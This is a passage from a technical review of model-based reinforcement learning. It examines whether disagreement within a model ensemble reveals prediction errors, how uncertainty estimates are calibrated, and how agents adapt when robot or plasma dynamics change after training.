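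A test on controlling nuclear fusion avoids that problem, since Chen and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and the task was to make one plasma property follow a target over 251 steps. The properties were electron temperature, ion rotation and a normalised measure of pressure. The tests ran in a neural-network simulator trained on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and the dataset had about 725,000 transitions. Returns are negative squared errors, so values closer to zero are better:

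| Method | Average return over the three tasks |
|---|---|
| Optimized | −71.0 |
| Weights added | −28.0 |
| Weights and search (BA-MCTS) | −20.6 |

The gain from the weights is large compared with the variation between training runs. The additional gain from the search is less certain, because each task had only three runs and their results overlapped. The simulator is itself a neural network, so an ensemble of neural networks may imitate it more easily than it could imitate a real tokamak.

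### Why the two methods disagree about penalties

Results on whether a penalty helps seem to conflict. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero, the score of BA-MCTS fell from 74.5 to 60.6, and that of the version with weights but no search fell from 71.1 to 55.4. NEUBAY, however, has no penalty and gains nothing on average from adding one.

Ensemble size could account for part of the difference. BA-MCTS used 6 to 13 models in these experiments, while NEUBAY used 100. With five models and no penalty, NEUBAY scored 65.9, not far above BA-MCTS without a penalty. But a large ensemble isn't enough by itself, since the earlier method MAPLE averaged only 61.3 with 142 models, a policy with memory, and a penalty. The most useful missing experiment is NEUBAY with five models and a penalty, which would test whether a penalty can replace the other 95 models.

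Rollout length has a stronger effect within NEUBAY. Cutting rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement shortens them to roughly one to ten steps, and the average score falls to 22.5. In the failed runs, the estimated values were far too high, which is consistent with the calculation with $\gamma^H$. The results for BA-MCTS, which used fixed lengths of 5 to 47 steps, show a similar pattern. Removing the penalty lowered scores by an average of 21.7 points on the five datasets with rollouts of at most ten steps, compared with 8.3 points on the seven with longer rollouts.

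This pattern isn't conclusive, because four of the five datasets with short rollouts involve halfcheetah. The halfcheetah-medium-expert dataset is also a counterexample. NEUBAY scored 109.6 there without a penalty, even with its shortest rollouts, while BA-MCTS without a penalty scored 26.6. Something other than long rollouts must explain NEUBAY's higher score.

One candidate is the share of recorded data in training, which was 80% for that dataset. Ni and colleagues describe a large share as a softened penalty, because it limits how much the policy relies on the model. NEUBAY also uses ten value networks to reduce overestimation, and its policy and value networks learn slowly from the history. NEUBAY has no explicit penalty, but these safeguards partly serve the same purpose.

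Memory probably explains little of the difference on locomotion. Without memory or a penalty, NEUBAY still averaged 75.8 on D4RL and scored slightly higher on NeoRL than the full version. The exceptions are hopper-medium-replay, where removing memory lowered the score from 110.6 to 47.2, and AntMaze, where it lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3. Ni and colleagues suggest that the agent needs memory in AntMaze to learn the maze's layout. The agent also can't see the goal, so remembering where it has already looked might help even if it knew the dynamics perfectly.

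Each experiment also favours the standard design of the method it tests. Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's settings without a penalty, then added one but kept the same settings. Chen and colleagues took most of their settings from an algorithm designed around a penalty, then removed the penalty. Retuning either altered version might have recovered some of the lost performance. Together, the results support only the narrower conclusion that a penalty is useful when rollouts are short and other safeguards are weak, but that a large ensemble with long rollouts can often work without one.

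### How tuning affects the scores

Small differences between published scores are hard to interpret because training and testing procedures vary. Ni and colleagues trained six policies per dataset and tested each at the end of training, while Chen and colleagues trained three and averaged the scores over the last ten rounds of training. Most of the scores for competing methods come from other publications, where training length also varied. In one table, MOBILE averages 0 on AntMaze with one set of settings and 28.9 with another.

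Both methods also use different settings for each dataset. For NEUBAY on D4RL locomotion, Ni and colleagues tried five learning rates and three shares of recorded data, then reported the best of the 15 combinations. The best of 15 noisy scores tends to be too high, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. If all the combinations were equally good, the best would look about 1.7 standard errors better than it was. The average standard error across the datasets is about 3.5 points, so the reported scores could be up to 6 points too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because some combinations were clearly better than others.

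Choosing the best of the five penalty weights for each dataset would raise NEUBAY's average on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 86.8, above every published method it was compared with. This 6.7-point gain is larger than the gap between NEUBAY and VIPO. But finding the best weight requires testing the finished policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset can't do. Ni and colleagues name better ways of evaluating policies from recorded data as a goal for future work.

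## Tests of whether disagreement between models reveals their errors

Averaging over an ensemble protects a plan only if the members disagree where they are wrong. Disagreement penalties and NEUBAY's cut-off depend on the same condition. Researchers can check it by running a rollout's actions in the real system, or a simulator of it, and comparing the outcome with the prediction. For a penalty, it may be enough that disagreement increases with the error. A planner that keeps a safety margin also needs the disagreement to be about as large as the error.

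### Infoprop

TS1 picks a new ensemble member at every step, which mixes the members' disagreement into the simulated motion. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the simulated world more random than the real one. Its simplest example is a point on a line that moves at each step by the chosen action plus a little noise. They trained an ensemble of five tiny networks on this example and simulated 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps with TS1. The simulated trajectories soon spread out much more than the real ones.

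In the earlier drift example, TS1's spread of 3.2 understated the uncertainty of 10, but the two results don't conflict. The motion was deterministic, so 3.2 also overstated the environment's randomness, which was zero.

Infoprop, the method of Frauenknecht and colleagues, tries to reproduce only the world's randomness. It treats the ensemble members as noisy sensors that all measure the same next state, and fuses their readings into one estimate. For a single state variable, where member $e$ of $E$ predicts mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, the fused variance and mean are

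$$\bar\sigma^2=\Big(\frac1E\sum_e\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_e\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2},$$

so members that predict less noise count for more. The epistemic variance $\delta^2$ is the average squared distance of the members' means from $\bar\mu$. Infoprop then draws a prediction $\hat s$ as TS1 would and pulls it towards the fused mean:

$$s'\sim\mathcal N\big(\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\;(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2\big),\qquad K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\delta^2}.$$

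The five cart-pole predictions from earlier (1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, each with variance 0.04) have a fused mean of 1.0, a fused variance of 0.04 and an epistemic variance of 0.02, so $K=\tfrac23$. A draw of 1.3 gives a next state with mean 1.2 and variance 0.013. Over many draws the total variance is 0.04, which is only the aleatoric part, whereas TS1 would give 0.06. Treating the five models as independent sensors would reduce the fused variance to 0.008, but Infoprop uses a rule that allows for unknown correlations between their errors.

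Drawing directly from the fused Gaussian would give the same distribution of next states. The extra step is useful because the variance that remains after the draw, $(1-K)\bar\sigma^2$, shows how much the model's uncertainty obscures the real next state. If all members agree, $K=1$ and nothing remains. Infoprop converts this variance into bits of lost information, so that doubling the variance adds half a bit, and sums the bits along the rollout. It stops the rollout under either of two conditions:

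- The loss at a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on recorded transitions, which suggests that the rollout has entered unfamiliar territory.
- The total loss since the start exceeds 100 times the loss of an exceptionally accurate prediction, defined as the 1st percentile on the recorded transitions. This rule limits the slow build-up of small errors.

On a simulated hopper, Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps, while MBPO's had spread widely after 11. Agents trained on Infoprop's rollouts matched or beat MACURA, a related method that limits rollouts to ten steps, on four tasks, and clearly beat MBPO. But better simulated data didn't always produce better learning. Training became unstable on a humanoid, and on the hopper a stricter single-step limit gave more accurate rollouts but less stable returns. Frauenknecht and colleagues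 suspect that the value networks overfitted to the data, and adding layer normalisation stabilised training on the hopper.

Infoprop also uses one fused model for its rollouts instead of averaging over models, and the disagreement affects only where the rollouts stop. If one member predicts a drift of +1 and another predicts −1 with the same noise, the fused model predicts no drift. The rollouts then contain neither drift, so the safety of a policy trained on them depends on the stopping rules.

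### Errors that every member shares

The fusion assumes that the ensemble is unbiased, meaning that its members' average prediction is correct, wherever Infoprop uses it. Infoprop uses the ensemble where the members disagree little, so this amounts to assuming that confident predictions are right. Frauenknecht and colleagues support the assumption with plots of the moving point and the hopper, where the simulated trajectories show no obvious bias. The moving point is an easy case because it follows a linear rule and the data cover it well.

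In a later overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues state that using disagreement this way requires networks with enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. Their bound on the gap between predicted and true return depends on the largest model error in the trusted region, so a single large error where the networks agree can make the bound useless.

An ensemble can't detect such a mistake. Member $e$'s error is $b+d_e$, where $b$ is the part that all members share. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels $b$, so disagreement depends only on the $d_e$. If the pole's true rate of turning were 2.0 instead of 1.0, the five predictions above would all be badly wrong, but their epistemic variance would still be 0.02, and any other quantity calculated from the predictions alone would also be unchanged.

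Ensemble members can share an error because they have the same architecture, because their data has the same gaps, or because a relevant variable is hidden. Wang's navigation task had a hidden variable, and disagreement there was almost unrelated to danger. Adding members doesn't help in any of these cases.

The members' errors are often only partly correlated. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the expected disagreement, measured as a sample variance, is $(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$. By the formula given earlier for $M$ models, the expected squared error of their average is $\big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\big)\,\sigma^2$. With five members, the typical error of the average is about twice the standard deviation between members when $\rho=0.8$, and about ten times when $\rho=0.99$. Disagreement can therefore correctly show where errors are large but greatly understate their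 size.

### Good ranking and wrong size

RWM-U, a dynamics model for a four-legged robot, shows this pattern. Li, Krause and Hutter designed it with a five-member ensemble and a penalty on disagreement between the members. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on ten 20-second recordings of the robot, which gave 20 non-overlapping trajectories. Over 100-step rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Disagreement ranked the errors better than the number of steps predicted so far, a measure that doesn't require an ensemble.

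However, the spread was too small. If errors are Gaussian and the spread is correct, 68% of them should be smaller than one standard deviation. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% were. Even for predictions one step ahead, only 16% were, so accumulated error can't be the whole explanation.

One likely cause is that the members share a recurrent network and differ only in small output layers, so 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. Singh trained similar ensembles and compared them with five fully separate networks. At one step, the squared error was 174 times what the spread implied for the released model, 7.6 times for Singh's shared-network ensembles, and 2.6 times for the separate networks. If correlated errors were the only cause, the formulas above would give correlations of roughly 0.99, 0.88 and 0.7. The comparison isn't exact, because the separate networks also had 3.5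 times as many parameters, and Singh's own ensembles were tested on only four held-out trajectories.

RWM-U's released code adds to the problem by feeding the average prediction back to every member after each step of a test rollout, as in the "expectation only" method. The disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only a single step from a common state. When Singh let each member follow its own predictions, as under TS∞, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. This supports keeping each simulated trajectory with one member, although the spread was still much too small.

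Singh also found a flaw in how the members learn their noise estimates. The training code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and uses its squared distance from the true outcome $y$ as the loss. The expected loss is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest when $\sigma=0$, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero regardless of the data. RWM-U's penalty doesn't use these noise estimates, but Infoprop's fusion would use them, and it assumes that the members don't underestimate the noise.

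A constant error in the size of disagreement matters little for a penalty, since a larger penalty weight can correct it. It matters more for a planner that treats disagreement as a physical distance, for example to decide how far to stay from a wall. Singh trained no policy, so the test doesn't show how much the wrong size would reduce the robot's reward. The test also covers only one robot and one way of walking.

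### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

RWM-U and Infoprop predict physical quantities such as joint angles, while the Dreamer systems compress camera images into a latent state and predict how it changes. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement still reveals errors in this kind of model. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a hopper, a walker and a running cheetah, with five runs of a million steps each per task. They repeated the experiment with a latent state built from categories instead of Gaussian variables and found similar behaviour.

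Dreamer has only one transition model. Berger and colleagues therefore trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. These networks measured disagreement, while Dreamer's own model generated the rollouts. From every trained agent, the researchers collected rollouts of 50 steps from 1,000 random starting states. They compared two main kinds:

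- In *imagined* rollouts, as in Dreamer's policy training, the model received no images after the start and the policy acted on predicted states.
- In *informed* rollouts, the model received a new image at every step and only had to predict one step ahead.

For each agent, they then chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten new rollouts of both kinds from each state. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder that recovers the robot's pose from the latent state. They executed each rollout's actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the decoded ones.

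Imagined rollouts from familiar starts became steadily less accurate while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the same level, while errors continued to build up. A rule that stops a rollout when disagreement is high would therefore miss most of the error in both cases. Infoprop's running total would at least keep the high early values in the second case, but Berger and colleagues didn't test it.

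Plots of the latent states suggest an explanation. Imagined rollouts that began in unfamiliar states moved back towards the common patterns of motion in the training data, which Berger and colleagues call an *attractor* effect. Suppose the real cheetah has tipped over, but the model predicts that it rights itself and runs on. Every later step of the rollout looks like ordinary running, which all five networks predict well, so their predictions agree even though the real robot could never have reached those states. In a similar running task, the predictions of an ensemble trained on physical states instead became unstable after an unfamiliar start, and disagreement rose with the error.

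The effect also made the predicted rewards too high. Across 1,000 starting states per agent, imagined rollouts systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, while informed rollouts predicted rewards accurately. This is probably because the familiar states came largely from successful behaviour, so a rollout that drifts towards them also predicts higher reward. A policy trained on imagined rollouts would then be trained as if its mistakes corrected themselves.

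The evidence that disagreement separates from error is stronger than the evidence for why it does. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so disagreement could have fallen even without an attractor. This can't explain the familiar starts, where the same tendency should have raised disagreement. Some of the error may also be harmless, since two running robots that are slightly out of step have very different poses but earn similar rewards, but the overestimated rewards show that not all of it is. The evidence for the attractor consists of two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation, not a definitive finding.

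### Disagreement about unfamiliar actions

A planner also needs disagreement to indicate error for actions unlike those in the data. Vakalis (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* with five image-based models of the running cheetah. The models shared a fixed image encoder, but their dynamics networks were trained separately. When the actions came from a trained policy, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error of the predicted image features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

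This is a serious problem for the cross-entropy method, whose first candidates are more or less random action sequences. If disagreement carries no information about the models' errors on these sequences, penalizing it can't steer the search away from those errors in the early iterations, when the candidates vary most.

One possible remedy is to add a measure of how far a predicted state lies from the training data. Vakalis gave disagreement and distance equal weight, which slightly improved the ranking of errors for the five original models but worsened it for two other kinds of model. The rank correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 for one and from 0.417 to 0.388 for the other, and distance alone did much worse than disagreement alone. The reliability of disagreement still varied widely between models, even though they all had the same task.

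### Ensembles and dropout for choosing the rollout length

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) use disagreement while training the dynamics model itself. Their model of a four-legged robot learns from its own multi-step predictions. These predictions are poor early in training, when long rollouts waste computation and may not improve the model much. Their method stops the rollouts in a training batch once the average disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold, but never before four steps or after 32.

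They obtained the following errors with an ensemble of five output networks on a shared recurrent network, averaged over three training runs:

| Length of training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Set by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The adaptive method was the most accurate over 160 steps. It also matched the 32-step accuracy of the model with fixed 32-step rollouts while using 72% fewer rollout steps.

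Dropout worked less well as a source of disagreement. Zymla and colleagues measured the variance of ten predictions, each made with different units switched off. At dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum throughout training. At 0.8 they lengthened, but the model was less accurate than the ensemble. Disagreement near the start of training, which set the threshold, rose from 0.083 at a rate of 0.1 to 0.385 at a rate of 0.8. The data were the same, so dropout's estimate of uncertainty depended heavily on the rate the researchers chose.

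The gains from the adaptive method are weak evidence that disagreement identifies bad predictions. Zymla and colleagues recorded the sequence of rollout lengths from the adaptive runs and trained new models with those lengths, without measuring disagreement. The new models were equally accurate. The gains came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, and disagreement was a convenient way to find a good schedule. The comparison doesn't include a schedule that lengthens the rollouts at a constant rate, which might have worked as well.

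In another test, closer to planning, Zymla and colleagues trained policies inside the finished model and ran them in the simulator. Without a disagreement penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited states with more disagreement. The gap between predicted and simulated returns shrank as the penalty grew. This would be expected if disagreement marks errors that a policy can exploit, but the penalty also lowered the predicted reward, which can narrow the gap without improving the policy.

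### Random samples from a single model

A cheaper substitute for an ensemble is a single model that can produce many different predictions. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, train a network to turn random noise into a prediction of future camera images in compressed form. For each candidate plan, the planner feeds in several noise samples and gets several possible futures. It treats them as an ensemble and scores the plan by

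$$\text{cost}=\text{average squared distance to the goal}-\beta\,U,$$

where $U$ is the variance between the samples. The term $-\beta U$ rewards uncertain outcomes, with the aim of making a robot look around when it can't see its goal, for example a fridge behind a counter.

These samples don't measure epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics. Feng and colleagues prove that for a well-trained model, the expected value of $U$ equals the true variance of the future given what the robot has observed. More training data therefore wouldn't remove that variance. The samples in this "ensemble" all come from the same weights, so if the model has learned the wrong dynamics, they all share its errors.

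Feng and colleagues also relate $U$ to *information gain*, the amount an agent can expect to learn from an action. They treat the random noise fed into the network as the unknown to learn about. This noise fully determines the prediction, so all the randomness in the outcome counts as information. By this reasoning, each toss of a fair coin yields one bit of information, although no toss helps to predict the next. The bonus could therefore attract a robot to a noisy motor as easily as to an unexplored corner.

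The bonus can still be useful in a kitchen where the furniture doesn't move, because the robot doesn't know where the fridge is and can find out by looking. More training wouldn't remove this uncertainty about the current state, but one good observation would. In 60 simulated kitchen episodes per method, a model with a single fixed prediction reached the goal 45% of the time. Averaging over sampled futures without the bonus raised this to 72%, and adding the bonus raised it to 80%. When less than half of the goal was visible at the start, the bonus increased successes from one in six episodes to five in six. When the goal was almost fully visible, it reduced them from 21 to 19 out of 22.

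The benefit of the bonus is uncertain because the numbers are small, and most of the improvement came without it. Part of the bonus may also just cancel the penalty on uncertain outcomes that comes from averaging the cost over samples. The average squared distance to the goal equals the squared distance from the mean prediction to the goal plus the variance of the samples.

### Calibrating dynamics models

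If disagreement ranks errors well but is too large or too small, real outcomes can be used to correct it. A model is *calibrated* when its 68% intervals contain the truth 68% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The simplest correction multiplies every spread by a constant chosen on held-out data. For the released RWM-U model, Singh found that the right constant grew with the length of the rollout, from 6.6 for one step to 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps.

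Singh therefore fitted a separate constant for each length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. The share of errors within one standard deviation returned to about 68%. At 100 steps, however, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a Gaussian, because very large errors were more common. The correction therefore worked best for ordinary errors and failed to cover some of the large ones that matter most to a cautious planner. For Singh's own models, tested on recordings not used to train them, the corrected spread was about right on average but often wrong for individual recordings.

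The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reports that better calibration can improve planning and exploration, but warns that a model may be calibrated overall and still fail in rare, dangerous situations. Suppose a model's 68% intervals contain the truth in 75% of ordinary transitions but only 5% of those in which the robot touches something. If contact occurs in a tenth of the transitions, the intervals' overall coverage is exactly 68%. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) addresses this by letting the correction to the model's uncertainty vary with what the robot's camera shows, so that it can adapt to places where the robot has collected no data.

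Calibration can expose an error that all ensemble members share, because it compares their predictions with real outcomes. But it can do so only where such outcomes exist, and if it corrects the ensemble's spread by multiplying it by a constant, a spread close to zero stays close to zero. The usual statistical guarantees also require future transitions to resemble those used for calibration. Planning can violate this requirement, because the search may lead to transitions absent from the calibration data.

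## Experiments in which the dynamics change after training

Averaging over a posterior and calibrating a model both assume that the system will keep behaving as it did when the data were recorded. When a robot picks up a heavy load or loses a motor, its dynamics change and the old data no longer describe them accurately. Whether averaging still helps depends on how probable the new dynamics are under the posterior.

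Suppose a cart's motor has strength 1, and the posterior for the strength is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the strength drops to 0.7, a planner that averages over the posterior already gives the new dynamics some weight, and new data can increase it. If the strength drops to 0.1, three standard deviations away, the planner gives the new dynamics almost no weight. If the motor keeps weakening as it heats up, the posterior has no fixed strength to settle on.

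More data narrows the posterior, which can leave a given change outside it. With 100 times as much data, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.03, and a strength of 0.7 is then ten standard deviations from the mean. An agent that has trained for a long time on one machine may therefore be badly prepared for a change in it.

### Why a posterior for fixed dynamics reacts slowly

Suppose the motor's strength falls from 1 to 0.5 after 1,000 observations, and the agent then makes 50 more. A posterior for fixed dynamics gives all 1,050 equal weight, so the estimate falls only to 0.976, which is $50/1050=4.8\%$ of the way to the new value. Moving it halfway takes 1,000 observations after the change, and moving it 90% of the way takes 9,000.

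The posterior is also far too confident. If each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.03, and the true strength is about 15 of those standard deviations from the estimate. Averaging doesn't help, because all the models with significant weight are wrong in the same way. By the formula for a motor of unknown strength, the averaging planner's push differs from the certainty-equivalent one by about 0.1%, and both leave the cart with almost half the distance to its target still to cover.

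Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, make the same point about Gaussian processes. With a fixed kernel and noise level, a Gaussian process's posterior variance depends on the inputs but not on the observed outcomes, so even very surprising outcomes can't increase it.

### Forgetting old data

The simplest remedy is to give old data less weight. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much less. Let $n_o$ be the number of old observations, $n_f$ the number of new ones, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $M$ the size of the change. The best total weight on the old data is

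$$\beta^\star=\frac{1}{1+n_f\left(\frac{1}{n_o}+\frac{M^2}{\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

With 1,000 old observations, 50 new ones and $\sigma=1$, the formula gives these weights and expected squared errors:

| Change $M$ | Best weight on old data | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights | Error with new data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
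| 0.5 | 7% | 0.019 | 0.228 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.908 | 0.020 |

Discarding the old data works better than weighting all the data equally once the change exceeds about 0.15. Below that, the old data are slightly wrong but numerous enough to be worth keeping. This threshold is hard to apply in practice because the agent doesn't know $M$.

If the dynamics never stop changing, the agent can estimate them from a moving window of recent data. With a drift of $d$ per observation, an estimate from a window of $w$ observations lags the true value by about $dw/2$ and has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/w$. The best window length is $(2\sigma^2/d^2)^{1/3}$, or 126 observations for $\sigma=1$ and $d=0.001$. The typical error then stays at about 0.11 however long the agent runs. Because some uncertainty always remains, averaging over it can always help, but for a motor of strength near 1 it would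 lower the expected cost by only about 1%.

Yang and colleagues tested forgetting on a simulated walking robot controlled by DreamerV3, which has a single dynamics model. They compared training on all stored data with training on the latest 10,000 transitions, and with a method that keeps a varied sample of past experience. The table gives average returns over five runs:

| Change | All data | Latest 10,000 | Varied sample |
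|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One actuator permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength, switching on and off | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting helped only after large, permanent changes, and it hurt when the old dynamics came back. In a separate set of runs, the short window lowered the return by 154 when actuator strength fell to 60%, but raised it by 68 when strength fell to 50%. The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. With TD-MPC2, another model-based agent, forgetting had no clear benefit after actuator damage, perhaps because the agent still scored about 800 when it kept all its data.

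Detecting a change was easier than deciding what to do about it. In all five runs, a detector based on how strongly the joints responded to commands found the permanent loss of strength one episode after it happened. The rule for choosing what to keep picked the better option in only three of the runs.

Iten and colleagues bound the regret of an agent that keeps only its latest $p$ episodes. They compare its return in each of $N$ episodes with that of the best policy for that episode's dynamics. The average regret per episode is then

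$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma_p^{3/2}}{\sqrt p}+\frac{P_N}{N}\,\gamma_p\,p^{3/2}\right).$$

Here $P_N$ is the total change in the dynamics, and $\gamma_p$ measures how hard they are to learn. The first term shrinks as the agent keeps more data, while the second grows because more of the data are out of date. If we ignore $\gamma_p$, the best $p$ is proportional to $\sqrt{N/P_N}$, so if the dynamics change nine times as much, the agent should keep a third as many episodes. If the dynamics drift at a constant rate, $P_N/N$ stays the same, and the average loss per episode need not shrink.

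In simulations of a pendulum, a running robot and a hopping robot, the maximum force gradually declined. Agents that discarded old data, through a moving window or periodic resets, accumulated much less regret than one that kept all its data. All the agents used ensembles, so the ensemble can't explain the difference. The agents that discarded data also partly reset their network weights at intervals, which may account for some of the gain.

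### Adapting one model quickly

Forgetting leaves the agent with little data, and a neural network usually needs a lot. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a network to be easy to adjust. At every time step, their method GrBAL takes one gradient step on the last $M$ transitions:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta;\ \text{last } M \text{ transitions}).$$

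Training optimizes the starting weights $\theta$ so that the adjusted weights $\theta'$ predict the next $K$ transitions well. The network returns to $\theta$ before each new adjustment, so outdated experience never accumulates in the weights.

The training data covered robots with different disabled joints or legs and ground with gentle slopes. The tests included disabling a joint or leg that had always worked in training, climbing a steep hill, and failures in the middle of a run. GrBAL did better than both the same kind of network without adaptation and a conventionally trained network that took the same sort of gradient step, so the network had to be trained to adapt. When a leg failed mid-run, GrBAL also beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment.

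On a small six-legged robot, GrBAL and the non-adapting model performed about equally well on the three surfaces used in training. GrBAL did clearly better with a missing leg, on a slope or with a load to pull, none of which had occurred in training. These comparisons did not include an ensemble, so they show that adaptation helps but not that it works better than averaging.

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) extends the idea to dynamics that change repeatedly. Its method, MOLe, keeps several models and weights each one by how well it fits the latest transition and how often it has applied before. MOLe adds a new model when a new one is the most probable explanation of the latest transition. If the method's parameter for new models is 1 and one model has been in use for 1,000 steps, a new model has to fit the latest transition 1,000 times better than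 the old one to be added. MOLe can return to an old model when the old dynamics come back, which a moving window can't do. It predicts with the single most likely model rather than averaging over all of its models.

Another approach is to infer what has changed. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) adds an encoder network that compresses the latest transitions into a short vector, called the *context*, which the dynamics model receives as an extra input. Training requires the context to help predict both next and previous states, which encourages it to represent lasting properties, such as the robot's mass.

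Context inference can be fast because the model has already learned how the dynamics may vary. Suppose the motor's strength is either 1 or 0.5. With a noise standard deviation of 1, 50 new observations typically favour the correct strength by a factor of about 500. The same 50 observations moved the equal-weight estimate only 4.8% of the way to the new strength. However, the training environments must include the relevant kind of change.

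Lee and colleagues trained models on robots with a range of masses, lengths and other properties, then tested them on robots outside that range. They compared a single network and a PETS ensemble, each with and without the encoder. The encoder reduced the gap between training and test performance more than an ensemble alone did, and adding it to PETS improved PETS as well. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that adaptation provides a benefit that averaging over models doesn't.

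### Averaging over simulators and stressing the worst ones

An ensemble can cover a change in the dynamics if its models already include that variation. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a policy for a hopping robot on simulators with random body mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The masses ranged from 3 to 9 and averaged 6. Each simulator keeps its properties for a whole episode, as each model does in TS∞.

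EPOpt repeats three steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators and run the policy once in each.
2. Keep the fraction $\epsilon$ of the runs with the lowest returns.
3. Improve the policy on those runs only.

With $\epsilon=1$, it averages over all the simulators. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it concentrates on the worst tenth. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the policies on a grid of physical properties without further training:

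| Training | Average return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average properties | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All simulators, $\epsilon=1$ | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst tenth, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |

Averaging over simulators raised the average return by 89% compared with training on one. Training with more emphasis on the worst tenth of outcomes then doubled the 10th-percentile return and lowered the average by only 5%. Evidently, an average-case policy can do well on most robots and still fail on a substantial minority. But these figures come from simulators with known equations and a few adjustable properties, and an ensemble of networks trained on one robot won't contain such a range of robots.

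Even when every training simulator had a mass of 6 and only the other properties varied, the policy trained with $\epsilon=0.1$ worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass varied too. A possible reason for this robustness is that extra friction or damping disturbs the robot in ways that resemble extra weight.

For a robot far from the initial distribution of simulators, Rajeswaran and colleagues updated the simulators' probabilities after each real episode. The policy could hop without falling after five episodes and did well after 11. The researchers drew candidate simulators evenly from the whole range, because draws from the original distribution would rarely have included the right one. This version combines averaging, caution and adaptation, so its success can't be credited to averaging alone.

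### CARL and cautious adaptation

CARL, an early attempt to make adaptation safer, builds on the PETS planner. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, first train an ensemble across varied environments in which failures do no harm. The agent then enters an unfamiliar environment, plans cautiously, and keeps training the ensemble on what it observes. They used four simulated tasks:

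| Task | Varied in training | Most extreme test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length 0.4–0.8 | 2.5 | Pole falls or cart leaves the rail |
| Running robot | Disabled joint | Front foot disabled | Head touches the ground |
| Car turning a corner | Car width 0.05–0.1 | 0.20 | Car touches the road boundary |
| Hand rotating two balls | Ball size 0.026–0.027 | 0.029 | A ball drops |

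*CARL (Reward)*, one of CARL's two risk rules, scores a plan by the worst half of its simulated particles. In the earlier example with three equally likely models, plan C would score 1 and plan B would score 4, so the planner would choose B even though C has the higher average.

*CARL (State)* also learns to predict failures, using labels from the training environments, and scores a plan by

$$R_\lambda(A)=R(A)-\lambda\,g(A).$$

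Here $R(A)$ is the average return, and $g(A)$ is the fraction of ensemble members that give failure a probability above one half, summed over the steps of the plan. The weight $\lambda$ is so large that one member predicting failure at one step lowers the plan's score by at least 10,000 points. Returns on the running robot were around 1,400, so one such prediction is nearly enough to rule out a plan. CARL (State) is therefore closer to worst-case planning than to averaging in how it handles failures.

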